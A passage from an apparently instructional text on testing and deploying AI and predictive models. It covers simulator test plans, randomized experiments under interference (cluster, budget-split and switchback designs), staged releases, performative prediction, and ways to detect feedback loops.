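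Letting agents message each other doesn't always help. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, each urgent patient had an agent, and fitting one in meant moving another patient's appointment. Opus 5 agents that could not message each other succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 70% for those that could. Both groups could read and write notes in the patients' records.

A third setting shows how to test a suspected cause. Groups of users ordered food or booked travel together, and one of them made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The user's agent almost always passed the request on, but the agent that placed the order had often not read the message yet. Paliskara and colleagues reran episodes in which Opus 5 teams had failed, this time blocking the final order until the agent had read its messages. The teams then honoured the request in 73% of cases. They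 also honoured it in 46% of cases when the failed episodes were rerun with no change, so comparing 73% with zero would have greatly exaggerated the benefit. Letting only a designated lead place the order gave 47%, hardly better than no change.

The scenarios were built to create conflict, so the results don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The single agent also sees every user's request, so it has an advantage in information as well as coordination. But a test of one agent working for one user would not have revealed the teams' problems.

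### A test plan

The benchmark itself needs testing first. A dummy that ignores its inputs, like the constant-speed driver, should score badly. If it doesn't, the benchmark probably isn't measuring what it was meant to. It also helps to switch off any component that can correct or override the model and see how much of the score remains.

Next, the builder can change one input at a time and compare the response with the one they expect. Before running anything, they write down the expected sign, delay and size of the response, based on physics, earlier experiments or expert knowledge. They then run the simulator twice with the same random numbers, changing only that input between runs. The difference between the runs is the effect of the change within the simulator. If the builder can't control all the randomness in the model or the simulator, they need to average over many pairs of runs.

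This test can find, in a single step, a player who forgets beer that is on its way. Suppose an order takes two weeks to arrive and a firm is 10 cases short. A player who counts the beer in transit orders 10 extra cases once, and the shortage is gone in two weeks. A player who looks only at the shelf orders 10 extra cases this week and again next week, and the stock then swings back and forth indefinitely, like the factory backlog described earlier. To tell the two players apart, the tester adds 10 cases to the shipments in transit and changes nothing else. The player who counts beer in transit orders 10 fewer cases, while the other player's order stays the same.

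Changing inputs one at a time can miss causes that work together. In the convection network, the fast-growing modes remained when Brenowitz and colleagues removed either upper-air humidity or upper-air temperature, but disappeared when they removed both. Two inputs that usually move together are worth changing both as a pair and in opposite directions.

The runs then need to get longer. An error that grows by 5% per step doubles every 14 steps, so it can be too small to notice in a short run. A sensible rule is to keep doubling the length until the conclusions stop changing, and to make the runs last several times as long as the slowest feedback loop that matters to the decision. Even this can miss rare events. One of the four 1,000-year runs of the climate emulator described earlier went wrong only after 500 years.

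Repeating the runs shows how often the system fails. If a system fails in 10% of runs, there is a 4% chance that 30 runs will all succeed. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with similar confidence takes about 300 runs. The worst runs deserve as much attention as the average, because a single very large order can do more harm than many slightly inefficient ones.

Finally, the builder can vary the other actors by making the drivers, firms or agents react faster or slower, replacing some with copies of the model, and adding copies until their number matches the planned release. If performance falls as copies are added, the builder can look for the resource they share and test a limit, a coordinator or a rule that makes the copies act differently from one another.

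### What a simulator cannot reveal

All these tests measure effects inside the simulator. If the simulator models cause and effect incorrectly, running it longer or more often will make the estimates more precise but won't correct them.

Two simulators can fit the same log perfectly but disagree about a new policy. In the example given earlier, the old controller always set u(t) = −0.5·y(t), and the log could not distinguish between these two systems:

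y(t+1) = 0.9·y(t) + 0.8·u(t) + v(t+1)
y(t+1) = 0.5·y(t) + v(t+1)

Suppose the first is the real system and the second is the simulator. A builder wants to correct deviations faster and tests the policy u(t) = −3·y(t). In the simulator, the action has no effect, so a deviation halves at every step and the policy looks safe. In the real system, the policy makes a deviation reverse its sign and grow by half at every step, which the builder could not have learned from the log or the closed-loop test. After ten steps, the deviation is a thousandth of its original size in the simulator and 58 times its original size in the real system.

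Many simulators deliberately leave out a response to the tested system's actions. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recreates 15 Beijing intersections in simulation and replays 800 traffic scenes recorded by roadside cameras, to provide more realistic traffic than the hand-made scenarios common in CARLA. The tested car's decisions change its own position and view, but the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever it does. Yu and colleagues chose fixed paths because existing models of reacting drivers can behave erratically at busy intersections, and because simulating so many reactions would take too long.

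Recorded traffic that doesn't react to the tested car can make a policy look better or worse than it is. If the tested car cuts in sharply, the recorded vehicle behind may happen to leave just enough room, while a real driver might brake hard or swerve. If the tested car stops where the recorded one didn't, the vehicle behind may drive into it. Simulated drivers who react avoid these problems, but their reactions may be wrong. A builder has to decide which error matters more for the policy under test, and can run both versions to see whether the conclusion changes.

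Matching historical averages is weak evidence that a simulator has the right causes. A better test is to simulate a past change imposed from outside the system, such as a price increase, a road closure or a change of controller, and compare the simulated response with what happened. The comparison is fair only if nobody used that change to build or tune the simulator. It also tests only that kind of response, so a simulator that correctly predicts the first week after a road closure may still be wrong about where people live five years later.

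When no such change is on record, the builder can construct several simulators that fit the data but are based on different causal assumptions, and run the policy in each. A policy that works in all of them is a safer choice than one that works only in the best-fitting simulator, although the simulators may all share a mistake. If the results differ, the builder can look for a small change to the real system for which the simulators predict different outcomes. In the example above, briefly reducing the controller's correction from 0.5 to 0.4 would be enough, because a deviation would then shrink by 42% per step in the real system, compared with 50% in the simulator.

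## Running live experiments when units affect one another

A simulator may contain its builder's mistakes, so someone eventually has to test the model on the real system. The usual method is a randomized test, which removes confounding by randomly assigning each unit, such as a user, seller or driver, to the new version (the treatment) or the old one (the control). But comparing the two groups also assumes no interference, meaning that one unit's treatment does not change another unit's outcome. This assumption often fails when units share customers, roads or money.

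Suppose 1,000 buyers each buy one item from one of 100 equally attractive sellers, so each seller makes 10 sales. A new tool improves a seller's photos, and buyers are 1.5 times as likely to choose a seller who has it as one who doesn't. If the platform gives the tool to a random half of the sellers, they make 12 sales each and the others make 8, so the test shows a gain of 50%. The treated sellers' extra sales all came from the untreated sellers. Once every seller has the tool, they are all equally attractive again and each makes 10 sales.

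Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, describe the problem with a linear equation:

Yᵢ = αᵢ + β·Zᵢ + γ·ρᵢ + noise

Here Yᵢ is seller i's sales, Zᵢ is 1 if the seller has the treatment and 0 otherwise, and ρᵢ is the share of the seller's competitors who have it. A full release changes both Z and ρ from 0 to 1, so its effect is β + γ. In an ordinary test, ρ is about one half for both treated and untreated sellers, so the difference between the groups is β. In the example, β is 4 and γ is −4.

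Interference can also hide a real effect. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) considers changes that reach content creators through their viewers. If a random half of the viewers gets the change, every creator receives feedback from a mix of treated and untreated viewers. The creators then all behave alike, so the test shows no effect on them, however large the true effect is.

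### Putting competitors in the same group

One remedy is to sort units into clusters that interact mostly among themselves and randomly assign each whole cluster to one group. If a share c of each seller's competitors is in the seller's own cluster, ρ differs by c between the two groups, and the estimate becomes β + γ·c. With c = 0.75, the apparent gain in the example falls from 4 sales to 1. It would fall to the true value, zero, only if no seller had competitors outside its cluster.

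Holtz and colleagues prove that clustering never increases the bias in a linear model if all the direct effects have the same sign and all the effects of one seller on another have the same sign. But clusters drawn at random hardly reduce the bias, and the guarantee doesn't cover a pricing algorithm that raises demand for some sellers and lowers it for others.

Holtz and colleagues measured the bias on the rental site Airbnb by running two experiments side by side for six days in March 2019. The guest fee rose for treated listings and fell for control listings. The researchers clustered listings using records of which ones people had viewed in the same search session, with at most 1,000 listings per cluster. In a randomly chosen quarter of the clusters, they assigned fees listing by listing. In the rest, every listing in a cluster got the same fee.

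| Fees assigned | Listings | Effect on bookings per listing | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing by listing | 647,377 | −0.345 | 0.013 |
| Cluster by cluster | 1,955,405 | −0.277 | 0.012 |

Higher fees reduced bookings under both designs, but the ordinary test overstated the loss because some guests moved to cheaper listings nearby. The two estimates differ by 0.068, which is 19.76% of the ordinary estimate, plus or minus 9 percentage points. This difference is a lower bound on the bias because some guests also compare listings from different clusters. If the clusters contained only half of the competition, the total bias under the linear equation would be 0.136 and the true effect would be −0.209.

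The clustered design needed three times as many listings to reach about the same standard error. An earlier version of the paper, *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020), estimated the bias at 32.6%, a figure the published analysis replaces. The earlier version also reported a second experiment, on price suggestions that hosts could ignore. The estimated bias in that experiment was 54%, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

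### Splitting budgets

Where buyers have fixed budgets, an experimenter can divide the money instead of looking for clusters. Liu, Mao and Kang (2020), in *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design*, describe an advertiser with $100 who pays each time a member of the site sees the ad. If the advertiser already spends the whole $100, improving how the site matches ads to members cannot bring in more revenue. But in a test that randomizes members, the advertiser spends more of the $100 on the treated ones, so the test shows a gain.

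Liu and colleagues' design, used at LinkedIn, randomly divides members into two halves and gives each half its own share of every advertiser's budget. One half gets the new matching and the other keeps the old. Since money cannot move between the halves, a gain in one no longer comes out of the other. They found that ordinary tests typically overestimated effects by one to two times.

The budget-split design was also much better at detecting effects. In both marketplaces studied, switching the whole market on and off would have detected an effect only about 5% of the time when a budget split would have detected it 80% of the time. That 5% is no better than chance, because a test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm equally often when there is no effect.

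A budget split assumes that each half behaves like the full market. This is plausible with millions of members, but Liu and colleagues warn that a campaign with very few members loses flexibility in auctions and may behave quite differently. The halves also share advertisers, so if an advertiser raises the total budget because of better results in one half, both halves get more money and the comparison misses that part of the effect.

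### Switching a whole market on and off

A switchback experiment alternates the whole market between the new version and the old one. Everybody has the same version at any moment, so treated sellers can't take sales from untreated ones. The difficulty is carryover, in which the version used in one period affects results in the next. If a ride-hailing company switches its pricing at noon, some drivers are still where they went because of the morning's prices.

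Suppose the market's state would settle at 0 under the old version and at 1 under the new one, and that it moves halfway towards its new level each period. If the company switches every 2 periods, the state soon repeats the cycle 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2. The average is 0.7 with the new version and 0.3 with the old, so the experiment shows an effect of 0.4 when the true one is 1. For blocks of L periods, the share of the effect that the experiment recovers is

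1 − (2/L) · (1 − 0.5^L) / (1 + 0.5^L)

Longer blocks recover more of the effect, and so does a burn-in, which ignores the first few periods of every block. Choosing each block's version by coin flip, also shown in the table, reduces carryover because the market keeps the same version across half of the boundaries between blocks.

| Design | Strict alternation | Coin flip for each block |
|---|---|---|
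| Blocks of 2 periods | 40% | 63% |
| Blocks of 6 periods | 68% | 84% |
| Blocks of 6, first 3 ignored | 93% | 96% |

Longer blocks bring these gains but make the estimate less precise. An experiment of 120 periods has 60 blocks if each lasts 2 periods, but only 20 if each lasts 6. With fewer blocks, one version is more likely to get the rainy days by chance.

In *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020) found the design with the smallest worst-case error when carryover lasts at most m periods, assuming only that outcomes stay within some limit. It flips a fair coin every m periods to choose the version, except that the first and last blocks last 2m periods. With 12 periods and m = 2, the flips come at the start of periods 1, 5, 7 and 9. The analysis uses an outcome only if the version has stayed the same for the previous m periods, which happens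 about half the time, and weights it by the inverse of that probability. If pricing affects a city for two hours, the company should flip a coin every two hours, whether it records data hourly or every half hour.

Carryover may instead fade without ever reaching zero, as in the example above. In *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, Hu and Wager (2022) assume that it shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each period. They prove that without a burn-in, the typical error of a switchback over T periods can't be guaranteed to shrink faster than T^(−1/3). At that rate, halving the error takes eight times as many periods, compared with four times as many at the T^(−1/2) rate that applies without carryover.

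A burn-in nearly restores the faster rate, but only if the effect is about the same in the ignored periods as in the others. If a company uses six-hour blocks that start at 6 a.m. and ignores the first three hours of each, it never measures the morning rush. Hu and Wager solve this by keeping the early periods of a block when the coin flip leaves the version unchanged, because those periods contain hardly any carryover from the other version. They count these periods double, to stand in for the ones they discard after a switch.

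Hu and Wager's theory suggests a burn-in of (t/2)·ln T periods for an experiment of T periods, where t is the number of periods it takes carryover to shrink by a factor of e. If periods are one hour long and carryover halves every hour, t is 1.44, and a two-week experiment of 336 hours needs a burn-in of about 4 hours. This is a rough guide because t is hard to estimate, and Hu and Wager recommend trying several lengths on realistic artificial data. They also point out that an experiment's result applies to the dates when it ran, so a test in December does not show what the same change would do in July.

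### When carryover changes the answer

Carryover only makes the effect look smaller in the worked example, but it can also reverse the sign. In *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments*, Xiong, Chin and Taylor (2024) used many past experiments at a ride-hailing company to estimate how the effect of a change depends on how long it has been in place. The effect changed sign over time in 68% of the estimated curves. For instance, higher prices at busy times may put riders off immediately but then attract drivers, shorten the wait and bring riders back. A company that switched prices every half hour might see only the initial loss of riders, just as a short test of the app's reminders would show only the gain.

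A burn-in removes this error only if it is longer than the slow response. An experimenter can look for carryover with the method of *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026), which tests the claim that no effect lasts longer than a chosen number of periods. If the test rejects the claim for three periods but not for four, carryover lasts longer than three periods and may last longer than four, because the experiment may have been too small to detect the longer effect. The method therefore gives a minimum length for carryover. It can also test for anticipation, which would occur if drivers knew the schedule and waited for the better-paid hours.

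The timing of the switches also matters. A company that alternates versions every hour runs the same version from 8 to 9 a.m. every day, because a day has an even number of hours, so it could mistake the morning peak for an effect of that version. In *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks*, Hu (2026) proposes drawing the length of each run at random. The chance of switching is low while carryover from the last switch persists, because a run that ends then yields no clean data. It is much higher afterwards. In long experiments, this design reduces the worst-case average squared error by at least 32% compared with flipping a coin to choose the version for each fixed-length block.

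Xiong and colleagues chose a design by adding artificial effects, modelled on those of past experiments, to the company's historical data. The best design had 33% less average squared error than the one the company was using. Most of the improvement came from giving both versions a similar mix of hours and weekdays. The design also made the intervals about twice as long on average and randomized their boundaries, which helps separate the change's effects from those of other teams' experiments in the same city. But the method needs many earlier experiments, and a new kind of change may have slower effects than those experiments showed.

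### Many regions or products at once

A single market provides only one random assignment per time block. Twenty regions with 56 six-hour blocks each provide 1,120 assignments in two weeks. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, randomizes promotions by region and hour. *Clustered Switchback Designs for Experimentation Under Spatio-temporal Interference* (Jia, Kallus and Yu, 2023) analyses such combinations of clusters and time blocks.

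They assume that an outcome depends only on the treatments of the unit itself and of known neighbours, now and in the past, and that the effects of the past fade quickly. For zones on a square grid that affect each other up to a distance h, the average squared error then grows no faster than

t · h² / (T · N)

where t is the time carryover takes to fade, T the number of periods and N the number of zones. (This leaves out constants and logarithms.) It is the product of the rates for switching alone, t/T, and for clustering alone, h²/N. Doubling either the duration or the number of zones halves it.

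The advantage depends on a correct map of neighbours. Jia and colleagues also assume that, given the treatments, each zone's state changes independently of the others. Delivery drivers may break this assumption, because a driver who moves between zones lowers supply in one and raises it in the other. Larger clusters reduce the problem but leave fewer independent treatment assignments.

Two recent designs improve precision by balancing the groups instead. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (Missault, Masoero and colleagues, 2025) covers online shops, where showing customers different prices for the same item may be illegal. Its design randomizes items over time, so that a fixed share of items is treated in each period and every item is treated equally often. On real and simulated shopping data, this gave much more precise estimates than randomizing items alone.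 All the results assume that items don't affect one another, which is doubtful when two brands of the same product are on sale. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) describes a design for experiments across regions, in which the assignment is redrawn each period to balance the outcomes so far. It allows for limited carryover but leaves effects between regions to later work.

### Effects slower than the test

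Some effects take months to appear, longer than most companies run a test. Google researchers directly measured one such effect, which Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) call ads blindness in *Focus on the Long-Term*. An ordinary test may show that more ads bring in more money, but over the following months, people who see many poor ads click less on all ads.

Running the test longer isn't enough, because the immediate effect also drifts with the season and with other changes to the site, and this drift can be larger than the learning. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain two ways to separate the learning from the drift. One is to end the treatment and show both groups the same ads, so that any remaining difference must come from what people learned earlier.

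The other works while the treatment is still running. Each day, the researchers randomly picked a new group from a large pool that normally saw the old ads and showed it the new ones for that day only. They compared this group with people who had seen the new ads all along. Both groups saw the same ads that day but differed in their past exposure to them. With the app's reminders, the same comparison would separate weariness from the immediate gain.

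After each of ten changes to the ads, clicking behaviour approached a new equilibrium along a roughly exponential curve, with the same learning rate for all ten. Experimenters can use such a curve to forecast the final effect. Suppose clicks have fallen by 3% after 45 days and by 4.5% after 90. The second 45 days added half as much as the first, so the total loss should approach 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …, or 6%. The forecast would be wrong if a slower response, such as people leaving for another search engine, had barely begun.

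Because each study took about three months, Google also wanted a proxy, a short-term measure that predicts the long-term effect. Hohnhold and colleagues found that the quality of the ads and their landing pages predicted the learning well for a fairly large class of changes. Partly as a result, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reported that the change benefited both users and its business.

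A proxy predicts a long-term effect only if that effect runs through what the proxy measures. Hohnhold and colleagues found changes to the page's appearance much harder to predict than changes in the number and ranking of ads. They also had few studies to fit their model to, and several tested similar changes, so holding out one of those to check the model could overstate its accuracy on new kinds of changes. Experiments on users also could not show how advertisers would respond.

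A long-term holdout avoids the need for a proxy by keeping some people on the old version for months or years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* uses such a group at Facebook as a nine-year experiment on advertising. The company had kept the group out of all its tests to measure the tests' combined effect. This kind of holdout doesn't show which of the thousands of changes mattered.

A long-running holdout also has the same interference problem as a short test. Suppose 99 of the 100 sellers have the photo tool and make 10 sales each, while the one held-out seller makes 6.7. The tool appears to raise sales by 50%, no matter how many years the company waits. Holding out entire markets that are fairly separate would show the true effect, which is zero.

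### Releasing in stages

A release in stages limits the harm a bad model can do, and each stage can also serve as an experiment. A sensible order is:

1. The model runs on live inputs, but nobody acts on its outputs. This reveals missing data and crashes, but no effects of its actions.
2. People use the outputs in one area that has little exchange with the rest, and can override them.
3. The builder randomizes several areas, or switches them on and off.
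4. Most areas use the model, while a random few keep the old policy.

Starting with 1% of users everywhere is often easier, but it spreads interference too thinly to notice. If one seller in 100 gets the photo tool, that seller makes almost 15 sales and each of the others loses about 0.05. Similarly, a single car using the navigation app described earlier would not cause a traffic jam. Releasing the model to everyone in one small town still creates the crowding, but puts fewer people at risk than a full release.

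Experimenters can measure the interference directly by varying the share of treated units between towns. Suppose the platform gives the tool to 10% of sellers in some towns, 50% in others and 90% in the rest, choosing the towns at random. In every town, treated sellers sell 50% more than untreated ones. But average sales per seller are 10 in every town, which shows that the tool only moves sales from one seller to another.

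Small stages can reveal large harms but not small ones. Suppose 5% of deliveries normally arrive late. Detecting a rise to 10% with 80% probability takes about 430 deliveries in each group, while detecting a rise to 5.5% takes about 31,000. These figures assume that deliveries are independent. When whole towns share a treatment, the number of towns matters more than the number of deliveries.

The builder should write down the stopping rules before the release begins, including the measure, the threshold, when to check it and who can switch the model off. Otherwise people tend to keep checking until they see the result they hoped for. If a change has no effect and somebody tests it at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data, there is about a 19% chance that at least one test looks significant. Testing at the 0.5% level each time keeps that chance below 5%. This stricter threshold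 makes sense for deciding to expand the release, but a looser one may be better for deciding to pause it, since a false alarm wastes only some time and a missed problem could do much more harm.

The wait between stages must be at least as long as the harm takes to appear and be measured. A release that starts at 1% and doubles every day reaches everybody within a week, so if the damage takes ten days to show, nobody will see it until the rollout is complete. Switching the model off may not undo the damage immediately, because stocks, queues and habits take time to recover. The builder should therefore test the return to the old policy at an early stage, when few people depend on the new one.

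### When there is no safe experiment

Some experiments are too dangerous even on a small scale. A stopping rule helps little if the first sign of trouble is a death or a collapsed bank, or if the action can't be reversed. Other experiments are impossible because there is only one unit and it responds slowly. A government can't switch its pension system on and off every month, and doing so would reveal little about how people save over a lifetime.

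The builder may still be able to test part of the decision. A hospital can't randomly withhold a treatment known to save lives, but it may be able to randomize which of two accepted doses a patient gets, or the order in which wards receive a new alarm. The builder can also use importance weighting if the old policy made some choices at random. Past changes imposed from outside, such as a law that applied in only some regions, can also provide evidence if the regions would otherwise have followed similar trends and did not affect one another much.

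All these methods measure something narrower than the effect of full release, so estimating that effect also requires a causal model. Results from two accepted doses are weak evidence about a third dose far outside their range. If plausible causal models give different answers about whether the untested part of the release would cause serious harm, and no safe experiment can distinguish between them, the builder can restrict the AI system to actions whose effects are known or leave the old policy in place.

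## Monitoring a model that changes what it predicts

Once a model is in general use, its effects show up in the data. A video site that predicts many views for a video may promote it, which brings in viewers. A traffic app that predicts an empty road sends drivers there and fills it. Both are cases of performative prediction, in which releasing a prediction changes the outcome or the population it is about. People usually monitor a model by tracking its accuracy and retraining it when accuracy drops. If the predictions are performative, relying on accuracy can keep a harmful model in use or lead people to withdraw a helpful one.

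### Retraining on the model's own effects

Suppose the site predicts θ thousand views for a typical new video, and the promotion that follows leads to

average views = 10 + e · θ

where e is the strength of the feedback. Every month, the site retrains the model by setting θ to last month's average. If e is 0.5, the predictions run 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, and settle at 20, which is correct because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. If e is 1.2, they run 10, 22, 36, 54, 74 and keep growing until the site runs out of viewers.

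Each forecast error is e times the one before, so the errors run 5, 2.5, 1.25 when e is 0.5 and 12, 14.4, 17.3 when e is 1.2. Errors that keep growing in the same direction after each retraining are an early warning that the model may be driving the growth, although an outside trend can look similar.

When e is negative, predictions undermine themselves, as in the traffic app. Each retraining then overshoots in the opposite direction from the last, and the swings shrink if e is above −1 and grow if it is below −1.

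Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, restate a general condition for convergence that Juan Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020. It involves three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The curvature γ is a minimum for how sharply the training loss bends as the parameters change. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Repeated retraining converges to a single model if

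ε < γ/β

and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error in the video example, γ and β are equal and ε is the size of e, so the condition is that e lies between −1 and 1.

Most neural networks have no such minimum curvature, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem also assumes that releasing the same model produces the same data, whatever came before. Many systems respond gradually instead. If only a tenth of the viewers' response appears before the next retraining, the predictions for e = 1.2 start 10, 11.2, 12.4, and each monthly rise is 2% larger than the last. Someone watching the site could easily mistake this for ordinary growth.

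Some of the methods that Fybish and Susnjak (2025) review in *When Predictions Shape Reality* slow down retraining, which works well against swings. With e = −1.2, moving only halfway to the new average each month makes the predictions converge quickly, but with e = 1.2, smaller steps only delay the growth.

### Stable models and good models

Let D(θ) stand for the data that appear after the release of model θ, and Risk(θ, D) for the model's average error on data D. There are two ways to define the best model:

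performatively stable: θ_S has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) of all models θ
performatively optimal: θ_O has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)) of all models θ

A stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data that it causes, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest error when each candidate is tested on the data that it would cause.

In the earlier lending example, a bank's interest rates rise with predicted risk and cause extra defaults. Suppose that when the bank predicts that a share q of some group will default, the share that does is 0.1 + 0.5q. Repeated retraining moves the prediction to 20%, where it stays because a prediction of 20% produces a default rate of 20%.

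| Prediction | Share that defaults | Average squared error on its own data |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (stable) | 20% | 0.16 |
| 0% (optimal) | 10% | 0.10 |

If the bank predicted 0%, it would halve the defaults and lower its error, even though the prediction would still be too low. Retraining will never lead to this prediction, because a prediction of 0% has an error of 0.20 on the data that the stable model produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "learning" for reducing the error on existing data and "steering" for changing the data so that the error is smaller. They compare stable models to echo chambers, in which nothing people hear challenges their beliefs.

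One can easily check whether a model is stable by refitting it on current data and seeing whether it changes. No such check exists for optimality, because optimality depends on data that other models would have caused, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains.

A model can minimize prediction error and still lead to a terrible outcome. Suppose the share of borrowers who default were 0.5 + 0.5q, where q is the share the bank predicts. The bank could reduce its error to zero by predicting that everyone will default, because everyone then would. A builder who cares about defaults has to include them in the measure the model is optimized for.

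### Accurate predictions are always possible

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that public economic forecasts must fail because people react to them. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps. But many decisions involve jumps. Suppose a hospital phones discharged patients whose predicted risk of readmission is above 20%, and the call reduces their risk from 30% to 10%. A forecast above 20% makes the true risk 10%, and a forecast of 20% or less leaves it at 30%, so no forecast is right. Each time the hospital retrains the model, the forecast switches between 30% and 10%, and the hospital restarts or stops its calls.

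Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that even here a learner can efficiently find accurate predictions if it may randomize. Let x be a person's features, p the prediction and y the outcome. For every test c on a chosen list, the average of

c(x, p) · (y − p)

can be brought close to zero, and for many kinds of test the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with n observations. The theorem requires outcomes within a fixed range, and predictions that affect a person's outcome but not the features. The hospital could give each patient a forecast of 19.9% or 20.1% with equal chance. Half the patients would get a call, and 20% would return on average. The forecasts would pass any test that doesn't treat 19.9% and 20.1% differently.

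But readmissions would be twice as high as if the hospital phoned everyone. Perdomo shows that a forecast can match the true probability and still have the largest possible average squared error. Suppose that forecasting a bank run with probability q makes its true probability q, so every forecast is accurate in this sense. A forecast of 50% explains none of the variation in outcomes and has the largest possible average squared error, 0.25, while a forecast of 0% prevents the run and has no error.

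A simpler solution is for the hospital to predict how likely patients are to be readmitted if no one calls them, as in the earlier example of court reminders. The forecast then stays at 30%, and every patient gets a call. Only 10% are readmitted, so anyone who compares forecasts with outcomes will think the model has failed.

### When accuracy monitoring approves harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital keeps the treatment for the patients a model predicts will live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who would have benefited most.

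Suppose there are two groups of 100 patients, and that with treatment 50% of the first group and 70% of the second survive for six months. The model correctly predicts that the first group will do worse. Doctors stop treating those patients, and their survival rate falls to 20%, so 30 more of them die.

The AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. In this example, it rises from 0.60 to 0.75. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, some harmful models had a higher AUC after release even without extreme treatment effects, and the rise was sometimes more than 0.1.

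They prove that the meaning of a change in AUC depends on the old policy and on who gets treatment under the new one.

| Old policy | New policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients expected to do well | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat only patients expected to do well | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
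| Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |

The table assumes two groups of patients whose sizes don't change, and an old policy that treated both alike. "Harm" and "benefit" refer only to the outcome the model predicts, so they leave out side effects. Few hospitals have such a simple history, but the table is enough to show that a higher AUC is not by itself evidence of success.

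Calibration, the other usual measure, has a different problem. A model is calibrated if half of the patients it gives a 50% chance of survival do survive, and likewise for every other percentage. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated after release, it was useless for deciding on treatment, because for each group of patients either the treatment stayed the same or changing it made no difference to the outcome.

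Poor calibration can therefore be a good or bad sign. The cancer model predicts 50% survival for the first group, but only 20% survive, while the readmission model predicts a rate of 30% and the actual rate is 10%. If engineers retrain the cancer model to correct its error, the new version predicts 20% survival. Doctors take this as further evidence that treatment is futile, and the model is now stable and calibrated, with a higher AUC than the old version. The records no longer contain any treated patients with fast-growing tumours whose outcomes could show that treatment helps.

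Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend evaluating the model with a cluster-randomized trial. The hospital randomly chooses which doctors or other caregivers get the model, then compares the average outcomes of their patients. They also suggest monitoring who gets treated and how patients fare in groups chosen in advance. Comparing outcomes before and after release gives weaker evidence, because other policies may have changed at the same time. They suggest building models that predict the outcome under each treatment or estimate the treatment's effect.

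### Adding noise to find feedback

A builder may not know whether a model affects its own inputs, especially in a large company where many models feed into one another. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, give the example of a search engine that predicts whether a page is news. It features such pages, they get more clicks, and the clicks make the next prediction higher. Today's and tomorrow's predictions would be strongly correlated even without this loop, so the correlation doesn't reveal it. Their method adds excitation to the predictions:

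1. Calculate today's prediction for each page as usual.
2. Draw a small random number for each page, independent of everything else, and add it to the prediction before the system uses it.
3. Record the original prediction, the random number and tomorrow's prediction.
4. Estimate how tomorrow's predictions depend on today's random numbers.

The random numbers can reach tomorrow's predictions only through the outside world, so any dependence beyond chance is feedback. If the feedback is linear, its strength is

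cov(tomorrow's prediction, noise) / var(noise)

The standard error is roughly the standard deviation of tomorrow's predictions divided by the product of √n and the standard deviation of the noise. If those standard deviations are 1 and 0.1, 100,000 pages give a standard error of 0.03. Wager and colleagues reduce this by first subtracting from each of tomorrow's predictions the value expected from today's prediction. If that removes 91% of the variance, the standard error falls to about 0.01. They also extend the method to feedback that follows a curve or jumps at a threshold.

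The pilot used a working search-engine classifier but simulated the feedback by altering about half of some 100,000 records from its logs. The noise was small, moving a prediction of 50% to about 52.5%. The method recovered the shape of the feedback fairly well, including a jump, even though the simulated feedback broke one of its assumptions. This shows that the calculation can work at a realistic scale, but not how often the method finds real loops.

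The method relies on the assumption that feedback adds an amount that depends only on the published prediction. Noise also reveals only differences between the effects of different predictions, so the method would miss feedback that raised tomorrow's values by the same amount whatever prediction was published.

Slow feedback loops are harder to find because noise that is redrawn every day averages out. A user who sees slightly more news today and slightly less tomorrow has no lasting change to react to. Keeping each page's or user's random number fixed for several weeks would help, but it would also make any harm last longer. Pages also compete for clicks, so the method has the same interference problem as an ordinary experiment.

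The method would find nothing in the cancer example because doctors measure tumour growth before they decide on treatment, so the model affects survival but not its own inputs. To detect the effect on survival, the hospital would have to add noise to the predictions and look for its effect on patients' outcomes, which would mean withholding treatment from some patients at random.

### The checkerboard test

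Some models output only a yes or no, so there is no number to which a builder could add a little noise. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, replace the model's answers with a fixed pattern for a while. For a lender, the test could work like this:

1. Divide applicants into income bands, and label the bands "will repay" and "will default" in turn, like the squares of a checkerboard.
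2. After 1,000 applicants, swap the labels, and keep swapping them after every further 1,000.
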